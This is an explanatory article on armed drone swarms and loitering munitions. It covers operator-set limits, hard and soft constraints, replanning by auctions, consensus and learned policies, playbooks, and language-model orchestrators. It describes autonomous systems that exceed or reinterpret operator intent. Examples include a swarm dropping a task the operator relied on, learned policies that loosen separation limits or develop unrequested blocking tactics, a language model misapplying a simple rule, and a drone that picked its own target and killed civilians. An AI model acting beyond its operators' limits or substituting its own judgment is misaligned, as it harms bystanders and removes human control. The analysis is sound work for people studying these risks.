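# Drone swarms and the limits their operators set: location, duration and mission parameters

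## What are drone swarms and loitering munitions, and what limits do operators set?

A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits or searches over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate and divide tasks among themselves. A swarm can consist of loitering munitions. The operator is the person who sets the task, supervises the system and, where a radio link exists, can give it orders after launch. Operators of both kinds of system often set limits on the area, the period of time, the types of target and the number of attacks. Software on the drones then decides whatever those limits leave open, including the exact target, place and moment of an attack.

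### Loitering munitions

Armed forces began to develop loitering munitions in the 1980s for use against air defences. Crews of mobile anti-aircraft missiles switched their radars on only now and then, so radar-homing missiles often had no signal to follow. The Israeli Harpy, from the late 1980s, solved this problem by circling over a suspected site until a radar came on, then diving at it without an operator choosing the individual radar. The Harop, a later Israeli model, can stay in the air for about six hours and carries a camera that an operator uses to choose the target. Most loitering munitions work like the Harop, but the term describes only how the weapon flies, not who selects the target.

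### What makes a group of drones a swarm

News reports often use "swarm" for any large number of drones. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reserve "true swarms" for groups that operate autonomously, exchange sensor data and adapt their behaviour to it. Drone light shows do not meet this definition because each drone only follows a routine written in advance, as the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out. Neither does Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, which Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* cites as an example of what drones can do without contact with one another when each has satellite positioning and its own pre-programmed target. A Turkish attack on a Syrian military convoy, which the press had called a swarm, actually involved several remotely controlled aircraft, according to the Bulletin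 of the Atomic Scientists.

These attacks were salvoes, in which each drone does much the same thing as it would alone, rather than swarms, in which what each drone does depends on the others.

Some weapons are borderline cases of swarming. Britain can fire its Brimstone anti-tank missiles in groups, which attack targets in order of priority. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* treats this as the simplest form of swarming. The same article describes the Russian V2U attack drones, which coordinate by sight. Each drone's wing colour marks its place in the queue, and if the drone behind detects that the one in front has missed, it attacks the missed target instead.

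*Defining the Swarm* (2022), an article from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre in Germany, proposed the elements of a definition when NATO had not agreed on one. It described a swarm as a formation of multiple entities that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective. This description relies on outward appearance, which suits a gunner defending a base, who cannot tell whether pilots or software steer the aircraft. It is less useful for discussing limits because it also covers twelve drones flown in formation by twelve pilots, each of whom can hold one drone back. In a swarm, operators give orders to the group, and JAPCC notes that some designs may not even allow a person to control a single member. A British brigadier likewise spoke of robots "commanded as collaborative groups" in a 2026 release from the government laboratory Dstl on an army trial with eight drones.

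Drone swarms are attractive partly because they could reduce staffing. Even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical systems, argues that one person giving orders in sequence cannot choose routes, resolve collisions, assign objectives and restore broken radio links for every aircraft before the situation changes again. It proposes that the person stop piloting and instead set intent and constraints, handle exceptions and give authorisation. Algorithms then divide the work among the drones.

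### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. In the Ukrainian system Pasika, for example, the drones navigate on their own to an area the operator has defined and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them to strike targets he or she has identified.

With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a person stops it. At a Swedish demonstration in early 2026, a drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked the objects it detected, flew to an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the parameters and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by to take over, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The strike did not require the pilot's approval.

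*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, classes a weapon with a human in the loop as remote-controlled rather than autonomous. But if the person approves the machine's calculation without scrutiny, the weapon may in effect be autonomous. A weapon with a human on the loop still counts as an autonomous weapon system. The US definition, quoted in full in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

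There may also be nobody in either position. In July 2026 Russian operators launched about six drones, which had no radio link back to them, towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One drone's software selected the target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

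### What the operator knows

A person who approves a particular strike can look at the target and its surroundings, wait for a bus to pass, or decide that the vehicle is actually a tractor. Someone who launches a searching system has no particular target to check in this way. Boulanin and colleagues explain that something in the environment triggers the attack, so the user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place. The user knows only the bounds within which all three must fall, so any judgement that someone would otherwise have made while looking at the target has to go into those bounds beforehand.

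Older autonomous weapons were easier to limit. Kayser and Pletsch cite Goalkeeper and Phalanx, guns that shoot down incoming projectiles. Such a gun stays in one position with its crew beside it, and its targets are objects in the sky with a simple signature. Many of its limits are built into the hardware. A drone that can cross a district and recognise several kinds of vehicle has no such built-in limits, so someone has to write them.

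### The limits one by one

Operator-set limits restrict where, for how long, how often and against what a system may act. They are part of the mission parameters, which also include the goal and the priorities. Details vary by product, but a simple design works as follows.

The operator sets the area by drawing a shape on a map. The drone stores the coordinates of the shape's corners, perhaps with a minimum and maximum altitude, and keeps comparing its estimated position with this boundary, called a geofence. An armed drone needs two geofences, one for where it may fly and one for where it may strike, because it can aim at targets outside the area where it flies. Operators can also set no-strike zones, which prohibit strikes inside them. Boulanin and colleagues suggest these zones for schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be.

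The time window is either a start and end time or a maximum duration after launch. The machine stores these limits and checks them against its clock. Someone must also decide whether the start of the final dive, the impact or the whole flight has to fall inside the window, since these can differ by minutes.

The operator restricts target types by ticking labels such as "tank" or "radar" in a menu. A recognition program turns camera pixels or radio signals into a score for each label, and the machine registers a match when the score for a permitted label reaches a set minimum. Kayser and Pletsch warn that a system may carry many target types in its database, and that a user who does not restrict them may be unable to predict what it will attack.

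To apply a limit on the number of attacks, the machine keeps a count. The limit means little for a lone loitering munition, because it can strike only once. The drones in a swarm must share one count. If each of eight munitions counts only its own attacks, none reaches a limit of three, and all eight may strike.

Abort and return rules pair a condition with a response, such as flying home if the radio has been silent for a minute. The machine stores the condition, a timer and the response. Boulanin and colleagues list stopping, self-destruction and return to a specific area as possible responses when a weapon malfunctions or leaves its bounds. Not every loitering munition can land again, so return is not always possible. An abort order, by contrast, is a live instruction from the operator to cancel or suspend an attack under way, and it works only if the weapon receives it.

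Some weapons require the user to enter such limits for each mission, while others offer a few pre-programmed modes. Kayser and Pletsch prefer the first approach because it gives users more options and forces them to think about the mission at hand. With a preset mode, the people who programmed it have done part of that thinking in advance, for a place they may never have seen.

### Hard limits and soft limits

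A hard limit blocks any action that would break it. A soft limit only makes such an action score worse in planning. Suppose that the planning software rates each possible attack by

$$\text{score} = V - \lambda d$$

where $V$ is the value of the target, $d$ is how far the target lies outside the permitted area, in hundreds of metres, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per hundred metres. One target has a value of 10 and lies 300 metres outside. Another has a value of 3 and lies inside. With a penalty of 2, the outside target scores 10 − 6 = 4 and wins, so the drone crosses the line. With a penalty of 3 it scores 1 and loses. A soft limit therefore holds only as long as nothing valuable enough lies beyond it. A hard limit removes the outside target from the list before any scoring takes place, whatever its value.

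Soft limits are suitable for formation spacing, which a drone may need to give up to avoid a collision, but not for the edge of a strike area. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes swarm software that balances progress towards the destination, collision avoidance and a tight formation. When an obstacle blocks the way, the software gives more weight to progress and to avoiding collisions, and the formation can loosen.

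Hard limits can leave a drone with no permitted action. If its battery is nearly empty and the only way home leads through a closed zone, it must break one of its rules, and the designers have to decide in advance which one.

### Three groups of control measures

Storing limits in the machine is only one way people can control an attack. Boulanin and colleagues sort the available measures into three groups.

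Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict target types, area, duration and effects, including the number of munitions, and add fail-safe rules. They narrow what the weapon can do so that its user can foresee the consequences. Controls on the environment keep civilians away from whatever the weapon might attack. Armed forces declare exclusion zones at sea, or put up fences and warning signs on land, as they already do around some minefields. Controls through human supervision keep a person informed and able to intervene when the situation no longer matches the plan.

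A combination of limits is sufficient if the user has "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in that particular setting. One group of limits can partly make up for weakness in another. If jamming makes supervision impossible, the parameters need to be tighter, and a long flight calls for a smaller area and a narrower list of targets. The study says that users would need to combine the three groups in all foreseeable scenarios, but it allows that supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances when the targets are objects and not people. It expects that keeping civilians out of a populated area will be hard.

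### An example: the valley mission

Take an invented mission. An army wants to stop rocket launchers from firing out of a valley at dawn. One operator launches twelve drones, four unarmed scouts and eight loitering munitions that can land again if they have not struck. All of them fly at 30 metres per second. Soldiers have closed the valley road until 06:30, which is a control on the environment. The operator enters these settings:

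| Setting | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Strike area | Rectangle of 6 km by 4 km | Hard |
| No-strike zone | Circle of 500 m radius around a village inside the rectangle | Hard |
| Time window | Final dives may begin from 05:30 to 06:15 | Hard |
| Target type | Truck-mounted rocket launchers, recognition score of at least 0.90 | Hard |
| Number of attacks | At most 3 for the whole swarm | Hard |
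| Supervision | Drone transmits a picture 20 seconds before its final dive and proceeds unless the operator cancels | Hard |
| Link loss | After 60 seconds without contact with the operator, no new attack; return | Hard |
| Return | At 20% battery or at 06:15, fly to a landing point 5 km south of the rectangle | Hard |
| Spacing | Drones keep 200 m apart | Soft |
| Search order | Northern half first | Soft |

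At launch the operator knows that there will be at most three attacks, that any attacks will begin within 45 minutes, and that they should fall within an area of about 23 square kilometres, on objects that the software scores as rocket launchers. The operator does not know which objects the drones will attack, or whether they will attack any. A drone flies 600 metres during the 20 seconds of warning. Because the warning is shorter than the 60 seconds of silence that the link-loss rule allows, a drone that has just lost contact can transmit its picture, receive no answer and strike without breaking its limits.

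## How does a swarm change its plan after launch?

The settings for the valley mission leave software to decide which drone searches which part of the valley, which one attacks, and which one takes over when another crashes. Losses, new detections, wind and low batteries soon make the first plan outdated, so the swarm replans during the flight by changing routes, roles, targets or the order of tasks.

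Some of these changes alter the plan more than others. A change of route gives a drone a new path to the same job. A change of role passes a job from one drone to another, for example when a munition takes over the search sector of a crashed scout. A change of target directs an attack at a different object. A change of goal changes the purpose of the mission, for example from stopping rocket launchers to destroying any military vehicle in the valley.

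How much a swarm can change its plan depends largely on how its drones coordinate. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) distinguishes swarms with a central planner from those without one. Without a planner, the drones either decide together, by voting or by auction, or each drone reacts to its neighbours and coordination emerges from these reactions.

### A central planner

A central planner is a program, on the ground or aboard one of the aircraft, that collects reports from all the drones and sends each one its orders. It works in a cycle:

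1. Each drone reports its position, battery level and detections.
2. The planner lists possible assignments and removes any that would break a hard limit.
3. It scores the rest and transmits the best one as orders.
4. When a new report changes the picture, it repeats the calculation.

*Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (2026) describes a planner, carried on a high-altitude platform, that moves rescue drones between regions. A learned program picks a region that needs more rescue capability. A separate procedure then finds a suitable drone in a region that can spare one. The platform reassigns that drone, takes new observations and recalculates what every region needs. This division lets the learned program choose among regions instead of among all combinations of drones and flight paths.

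A centrally planned swarm is easier to predict than a decentralised one, and the planner finds workable solutions quickly. But Verbruggen also notes that the planning requires heavy computation, orders take time to reach every drone, and the swarm depends on its leader. If the enemy shoots down or jams the aircraft that carries the planner, the other drones are left with their last orders and any fallback rules set before launch.

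### Flocking rules

Flocking needs no planner and hardly any communication. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting the path of each bird, so he gave every simulated bird the same simple behaviour and let the flock's motion result from it. Later accounts, such as the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Boids*, reduce the behaviour to three rules:

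- Separation: steer away from a neighbour that is too close.
- Alignment: adjust your velocity towards the average velocity of your neighbours.
- Cohesion: move towards the average position of your neighbours.

In a drone, each rule produces an acceleration, and the software adds them up:

$$a_i = w_s\,s_i + w_a(\bar v_i - v_i) + w_c(\bar x_i - x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ and $v_i$ are the position and velocity of drone $i$, and $\bar x_i$ and $\bar v_i$ are the averages for its neighbours. The vector $s_i$ points away from neighbours that are too close, and the three weights $w$ set the strength of each rule. Suppose a drone has neighbours 100 and 500 metres to its east, and the intended spacing is 200 metres. Separation pushes it west, away from the near neighbour, while cohesion pulls it east, towards the average position at 300 metres, and the weights determine which way it goes.

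When a drone drops out, the others close the gap without any message about the loss, because the averages have changed. None of the three rules refers to a target or a task, so flocking alone can change only routes. A flocking swarm can also get stuck. *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares controllers and reports that the success rate of one rule-based method fell below 10% among dense obstacles. Pushes from several sides probably cancelled out, leaving the drones with no direction to move in.

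### Consensus by exchanging estimates

Drones often need to agree on a number before they can act together: where a launcher is, when to start, which way to turn. They can do this by repeatedly moving their own estimates towards those of their neighbours:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \varepsilon \sum_{j \in N_i} (x_j - x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is drone $i$'s estimate, $N_i$ is the set of drones within radio range of it and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the step.

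Suppose three drones estimate how far along the valley road a launcher stands. A and B estimate 100 metres and C estimates 160. A and C are each in contact only with B. With $\varepsilon = 1/3$, the estimates of A, B and C become 100, 120 and 140 after one exchange, and about 107, 120 and 133 after two. After ten exchanges, all three are within a metre of 120, the average of the original estimates, even though A and C never communicated directly.

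The drones can agree on a wrong estimate. If a fault keeps C's estimate fixed at 160, the same formula moves A's and B's estimates all the way to that incorrect value.

Drones can also vote between options, such as two search areas. According to Verbruggen, programmers can give the drones different "personalities" that affect how they vote. Programmers mostly choose these settings during development, because the effect of changing them later is hard to predict.

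### Auctions

An auction is a common way for a swarm to decide which drone does which task, a process called task allocation. Each drone's software calculates a bid for each task from factors such as distance, remaining battery and sensor quality. A high bid means the drone could do the task well.

Suppose three drones can each take one task:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 9 | 6 | 2 |
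| Drone B | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Drone C | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The highest bid wins each round. A's bid of 9 for task 1 is the highest in the table, so A takes that task. Among the remaining drones and tasks, B's bid of 7 for task 2 is the highest, so B takes task 2. C then takes task 3 with its bid of 6. The winning bids total 22.

Now A crashes. When its messages stop, the other two drones delete its bids and hold the auction again, without an order from the operator. B's bid of 8 for task 1 is now the highest, so B leaves task 2 and turns towards task 1. C keeps task 3 because it bids 6 for that task and only 4 for task 2. The swarm drops task 2 because no drone is left to do it.

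The swarm's new total is 14, one point more than if B had stayed where it was. Suppose that task 1 is an attack on a launcher and task 2 is to keep a camera on the road out of the village. The swarm has then moved B from watching the road to attacking the launcher for a gain of one point on a scale that a programmer chose. None of the operator's limits prevents this, because none requires anyone to watch the road.

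Under a different auction rule, the swarm would offer only the lost drone's tasks and let the other drones keep theirs. B would then stay on task 2, and task 1 would go undone because no drone is free. So whether an attack takes place after A is lost depends on a software detail the operator may never have seen.

Silence is also weak evidence of a crash. Drone A may have lost only its radio and still be flying to task 1, in which case two drones will arrive there.

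#### Auctions without an auctioneer

The example assumes that someone compares the bids. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) shows how vehicles can do this among themselves. In the paper's consensus-based bundle algorithm, each drone can take several tasks. For each task, it records the highest bid it has made or received and which drone made that bid. The algorithm alternates between two phases.

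In the first phase a drone builds its bundle, an ordered list of tasks. For every open task it calculates how much its total score would rise if it fitted the task into its route:

$$c_{ij} = S(\text{route with task } j) - S(\text{route without it})$$

Each drone adds the task with the greatest gain to its list, provided that its bid for the task exceeds the highest recorded bid. It then recalculates the gains and repeats the process until its list is full.

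Then the drones exchange records with their neighbours. A drone that finds a higher bid for one of its tasks gives that task up. It also gives up every task it added later, because it valued those tasks assuming it would do the earlier one first. It then rebuilds its list. The exchange stops when the records no longer change, and each task then has at most one owner.

In the valley, a scout could hold a bundle of several search sectors, but a munition could hold only one attack because it can strike only once. For drones that can hold only one task, Choi and colleagues give a simpler version, the consensus-based auction algorithm.

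Both versions provably reach an assignment without conflicts, even when the drones have different information about the situation. The proof assumes that taking on one task never raises the score of another task for the same drone. It also assumes that messages can travel between all members, directly or through other drones. If jamming splits the swarm in two, each half can reach its own agreement, and both may assign a drone to the same target.

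The assignment may not be the best possible. Suppose A bids 10 for task 1 and 9 for task 2, while B bids 9 for task 1 and 0 for task 2. Taking the highest bid first gives A task 1 and leaves B with task 2, for a total of 10. Swapping the tasks would give 18. Under the scoring condition, and if the drones' information is accurate, the total is at least half of the best possible total.

*Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026) uses a reverse auction to reassign the work of lost drones. The lowest bid wins, and bids rise with the distance a drone has to fly. A crash or an empty battery counts as a "liquidation" that immediately puts the drone's search sectors back up for auction, and the remaining drones divide them without central intervention. The swarm completed 93% of its missions even with heavy losses. This method is close to ideal for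 a search, where it hardly matters which drone flies over a field, but in an attack the replacement may come from another direction and have a worse view of what is next to the target.

### Learned coordination

With the methods so far, a programmer writes the rule that connects what a drone senses with what it does. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a training program finds this rule, called a policy, by trial and error, mostly in simulation. The programmer writes a reward instead, such as points for each area searched and a deduction for each collision. Training then adjusts the policy to increase the expected total

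$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a decentralised design, each drone then carries a copy of the policy and applies it to its own observations.

Researchers remove drones during training so that the policy learns to cope with losses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026), the training program keeps a fixed number of places for drones and marks which are active. When a drone fails, its place stops contributing to the learning, but the mission continues for the rest of the team. The remaining drones can still earn the reward for the unfinished work, so the policy learns to redistribute that work without a hand-written rule for who takes over what.

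The work of Zhou and colleagues is among the broadest demonstrations so far. They start from an "energy" that is low when the drones do what their designers want, and train each drone with the reward

$$r_i = -\Big(\psi_i + \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i}\psi_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $\psi_i$ penalises drone $i$ for its relation to its surroundings, such as being far from its goal or close to an obstacle. The terms $\psi_{ij}$ penalise it for its relation to each neighbour $j$, such as flying too close or in a different direction. Training with different weights on these terms produced separate policies for tasks such as racing and formation flight. A small additional network then blends the policies during the mission.

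Eight drones exploring an area split into two groups and covered 97.7% of it within 50 seconds. When one drone in each group failed after 28.5 seconds, the others spread out and reached 98.2%. When an entire group dropped out, the other continued more slowly and reached 91.1%. In an outdoor test, one drone switched from searching to watching a target the swarm had found, while the rest kept searching. A higher-level planner supplied the objectives in the exploration tests, so the learned policy handled the movement but did not plan the whole mission.

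Other recent projects cover parts of the problem:

- *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (2026) deals with swarms whose radio network has broken into pieces. The training program learns from the fastest successful recoveries of several older methods. Its designers trained it on 20 drones and applied it, without retraining, to networks of up to 500.
- In *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teams of two to four drones caught a single evader in every run without obstacles. The policy also surrounded an evader outdoors. There the pursuers received the evader's position from a shared positioning system and did not have to detect it themselves, so the flights tested the chase and not the recognition of a target.
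- *CrazyMARL* (2025) put an identical policy on each of two small quadrotors that carried a load on cables. They had no coordinator and exchanged no messages, but a motion-capture system supplied the positions of the load and of the other drone.

Limits can become soft in a learned policy. In the reward used by Zhou and colleagues, avoiding collisions is one term in a sum, which makes it a soft limit. They acknowledge that they have not established formal safety guarantees for cases where sensing, communication or positioning is badly degraded. In *Decentralized Real-Time Planning for Multi-UAV Cooperative Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025), a hard limit became a soft one. The "teacher", a conventional planner, enforced a minimum separation between the drones. The "student", a policy trained to imitate it, has no data on the other drones' positions and only tends to keep its distance.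 In real flights the drones occasionally came closer than the 1 metre minimum, though they usually recovered.

Explicit limits can also leave a planner with no permitted movement. This sometimes happened in crowded settings with the planners that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, which calculate permitted movements during the flight. The learned policy succeeded in 96 to 100% of runs in the same simulations, which had up to 100 drones, but real flights have used no more than 16.

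### Which method can change what

| Method | Route | Role | Target | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it assigns targets | Only if someone has programmed several goals |
| Flocking rules | Yes | No | No | No |
| Consensus | Yes | Yes, if the drones vote on roles | Yes, if they vote on targets | Only if goals are among the options |
| Auction | Yes, through the order of tasks | Yes | Yes, if new detections become tasks | No, but it can drop tasks |
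| Learned policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its actions include choosing a target | Not openly, but it may pursue something other than the operator's goal |

For most methods, the answer under "target" depends on who may add to the list of options. An auction only distributes targets if the operator alone can enter them, but it selects targets if every detection above the minimum recognition score automatically becomes a task.

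Changes of goal are rarer, because these methods take the goal from outside. In a learned policy, though, the goal exists only as a reward written during development, and the operator's command is one input among several. The blending network of Zhou and colleagues receives a task command together with the drone's observations. Early in training it has to follow the command closely, but the program then relaxes this requirement and the network relies increasingly on the local situation. The drone flies smoothly as a result, but the command alone does not determine its behaviour. Software that writes the goals and the task list itself, such as a language model that interprets an operator's orders, could change the goal more directly.

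### Why the rules of one drone do not reveal what the group will do

An engineer cannot tell from drone B's bidding rule alone that B will leave the village road at 05:50, because that also depends on A's crash, C's bids and which messages arrived in time. Behaviour that results from interactions and is not written in any single drone's program is called emergent behaviour.

The number of combinations is part of the difficulty. If each of twelve drones can be in any of ten states, the swarm can be in $10^{12}$ states, and a thirteenth drone multiplies this by ten. Verbruggen adds that messages arrive at different times, that no drone knows the state of the whole swarm, and that programmers include some randomness so that the drones do not all do the same thing at once. Engineers can check that each drone meets its specification, but those checks do not establish how the group will behave,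 so they run many experiments and adjust the rules until the group does what they want. Researchers are working on ways to formally check whole swarms.

Because drones switch tasks at a threshold, small differences in weather or battery charge can send a weapon to another place, even if every drone works as its designers intended. B moved to task 1 because its bid there was 8, against 7 for task 2. A headwind that lowered the 8 to 6.9 would have kept B on the road.

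Learning adds behaviour that nobody specified. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two drones to race each other. The drones earned points for passing gates and finishing laps, with more for the drone in the lead, and lost points for crashes and violent turns. The reward had no term for blocking, but in a real race the leading drone flew wide into a gate and forced its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the frame. The drones also slowed down after their opponent crashed, since they could then collect the remaining points safely.

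The same policy won about 91% of its simulated races, but it crashed in all three races against a real opponent that had learned by another method and flew badly. In two of those races, it had a clear lead when it crashed. Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict how such a policy will perform against new opponents. Their drones were racing each other, but drones in a swarm also react to one another, and a damaged or jammed teammate may behave in ways that never came up in training.

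Looking inside the policy helps only a little. Zhou and colleagues built a simpler model to explain how much attention each drone gives each neighbour. The model accounted for about 62% of the variation, and they say it does not show whether these attention patterns make the swarm more successful.

### A fixed list of plays

A swarm is more predictable if it can choose only from behaviours that people have approved beforehand. The US Air Force tried this in its Golden Horde programme with glide bombs that could communicate with one another. These are neither drones nor loitering munitions, but the coordination problem is the same. The software contained a "playbook" of set group behaviours, called plays, that the weapons could switch on or off when certain conditions held. A mission planner also loaded rules of engagement, which constrained the choice of targets. According to Janes' *AFRL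 completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, the system selects only from the set plays and cannot violate the rules.

If each of eight weapons can independently do any of five things, the group has $5^8$, or 390,625, joint actions. Limiting the group to five plays leaves five kinds of joint action, which a team can test one by one. Each play still leaves details open, including which weapon goes to which target.

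On 15 December 2020, in the programme's first flight test, an F-16 released two of the bombs. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that they made contact with each other, detected a GPS jammer, determined from the rules that it was not the most important target, and together identified two targets of higher priority. But someone had loaded the software incorrectly, so the new coordinates never reached the navigation system and both bombs hit a fail-safe location. Verbruggen (2021) wrote in *Drone swarms* that they bombed the wrong target. They did miss the targets they had selected, but according to AFRL, people had designated the location they hit for such a failure.

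The loading error and the fallback coordinates, not the playbook, determined where the bombs fell. Anyone who relies on a list of plays therefore has to choose the fallback location as carefully as the targets.

The later tests went further by changing targets during the flight. AFRL (2021) reported that in February 2021 four bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times. In May, a ground station sent six bombs a new high-priority target on the way, according to AFRL (2021). So the software changed the targets within its rules in February, but in May the order came from outside the swarm.

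AFRL called the weapons "semi-autonomous" because they kept to approved plays and rules. The list of plays prevents them from changing their goal and restricts changes of role. But a play such as "attack the two highest-priority targets together" still lets the software pick the targets after release, within the rules of engagement.

Verbruggen also objects that playbooks reflect the designers' intentions rather than the operator's. An operator whose situation fits none of the plays has to choose the nearest one. Preset modes for limits have the same weakness. In playbooks, it is a reasonable trade-off for behaviour that people have tested, provided that the operator can also forbid individual plays for a given mission.

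### Has the operator authorised the change?

Defenders of swarms answer worries about replanning by saying that it is what the operator asked for. Someone who launches twelve drones into a defended valley expects to lose some of them and wants the others to carry on. *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that people will command at the level of the mission, and that as swarms grow, people will have to control the swarm as a whole rather than its members. On this view, an operator who has set an area, a time window, target types and a maximum number of attacks has already accepted every plan that stays within those limits.

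This argument is convincing for routes. Nobody who orders a search cares whether a drone passes a hill on the left or the right, as long as it stays inside the area where it may fly. The argument also holds for most changes of role, because dividing the work is the reason for using a swarm. The exception is a role that the operator relied on when deciding to attack. If the operator accepted the risk of a strike near the village because a scout would be watching the road, a new plan that takes the scout away removes a condition of that decision.

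Whether a swarm may switch targets after launch depends on the order it was given. An order to destroy "up to three truck-mounted rocket launchers inside this rectangle" covers a switch from one launcher to another. An order to destroy one particular launcher, which the operator has seen standing alone in a field, does not cover a switch to a second one beside a farmhouse, even if both are the same model and inside the rectangle. The swarm is not authorised to change its goal unless the operator listed the other goal as an alternative.

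The reply is also incomplete because most limits prohibit actions and don't require the swarm to complete its tasks, so dropping task 2 broke none of them. To keep the road under observation, the operator of the valley mission would need another hard limit: no drone may begin its final dive unless a scout has sent a picture of the road within the last 30 seconds. B could then still win task 1 after A was lost, but it would have to circle until another drone took over the watch.

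## What changes when an AI language model turns orders into drone tasks?

In the valley mission, the operator had to enter every setting. A large language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, can write those settings from a typed or spoken sentence. This makes it useful in an orchestrator, software that turns one operator's instructions into tasks for many different unmanned vehicles. But the drones then follow the model's interpretation of the order, which can differ from what the operator meant.

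### From a sentence to a drone command

Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, describe an orchestrator that works in a loop:

1. The user types a mission, such as covering an area. The model receives it together with a fixed text that describes its role, its tools and rules such as keeping a safe distance between drones.
2. The model works out goals and steps. For some missions it can call a planning tool, which is ordinary software that calculates, for example, one viewpoint per drone.
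3. The model requests an action from a particular drone, such as taking off or flying to a set of coordinates. A gateway checks the format of the request and passes it to the drone's interface, which translates it for the autopilot.
4. Positions, battery levels and sensor readings come back as text, and the software adds them to the conversation.
5. The model reads the longer conversation, revises its plan and makes the next request. The loop ends when the mission is complete, turns out to be impossible, or someone stops it.

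The drone's interface enforces a few basic conditions, such as requiring a take-off order to include an altitude above zero. The safe distance is only a sentence in the model's instructions, so it is at best a soft limit. If the model tries to end the mission while a drone is still in the air, the software adds a reminder to the conversation, but this reminder is also only text.

Iannoli and colleagues tested the system with ten simulated drones, six models and four missions. They ran each combination ten times from identical starting conditions, and nobody helped during the runs. Four of the models had these success rates:

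| Mission | GLM 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover 400 m by 300 m, with a planning tool | 100% | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Cover the same area without the tool | 70% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Fly into a star formation | 50% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Read four sensors and decide whether to irrigate | 90% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

The two coverage rows are not comparable. Without the tool, a run counted as a success if at least one drone took off and landed inside the area and no drones collided. With the tool, every drone had to reach its position, land and switch off its motors. GPT-5.2's drones often reached their positions but failed to finish landing. To make the formation test hard, the software sent drones to distant positions so that their paths were likely to cross. GPT-5.2 had three collisions in its ten runs and GLM 4.7 had two. The two smaller models, Claude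 Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, completed no irrigation runs.

The irrigation test is the most relevant to operator-set limits because its rule has the same form as one such as "attack only at a recognition score of at least 0.90". The model had to start the water if average humidity was below 57% or average temperature was above 30 °C, a rule that one line of conventional code applies without error. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate unnecessarily, while DeepSeek tended to leave the water off when irrigation was required.

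Later models are better at flying drones, at least when they control only one. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected eleven models to a simulated drone. With one of the two autopilots they used, eight models completed at least 90% of their trials on six ordinary tasks, such as flying a square or returning to the launch point.

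### The US orchestrator challenge

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) announced up to $100 million in awards. Companies compete in successive rounds and drop out if they fail one. According to DroneDJ (2026), the challenge has five phases, starting with software and ending with live demonstrations that include what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination".

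Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the warfare group, wanted people to command through plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes a sample order from the guidance for companies, which tells the vehicles to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order does not specify what counts as a threat or what the vehicles should do once one has crossed. A soldier could ask, but the orchestrator may not be able to, because the guidance also requires it to work when the radio link comes and goes. The guidance therefore calls for a realistic display of communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control".

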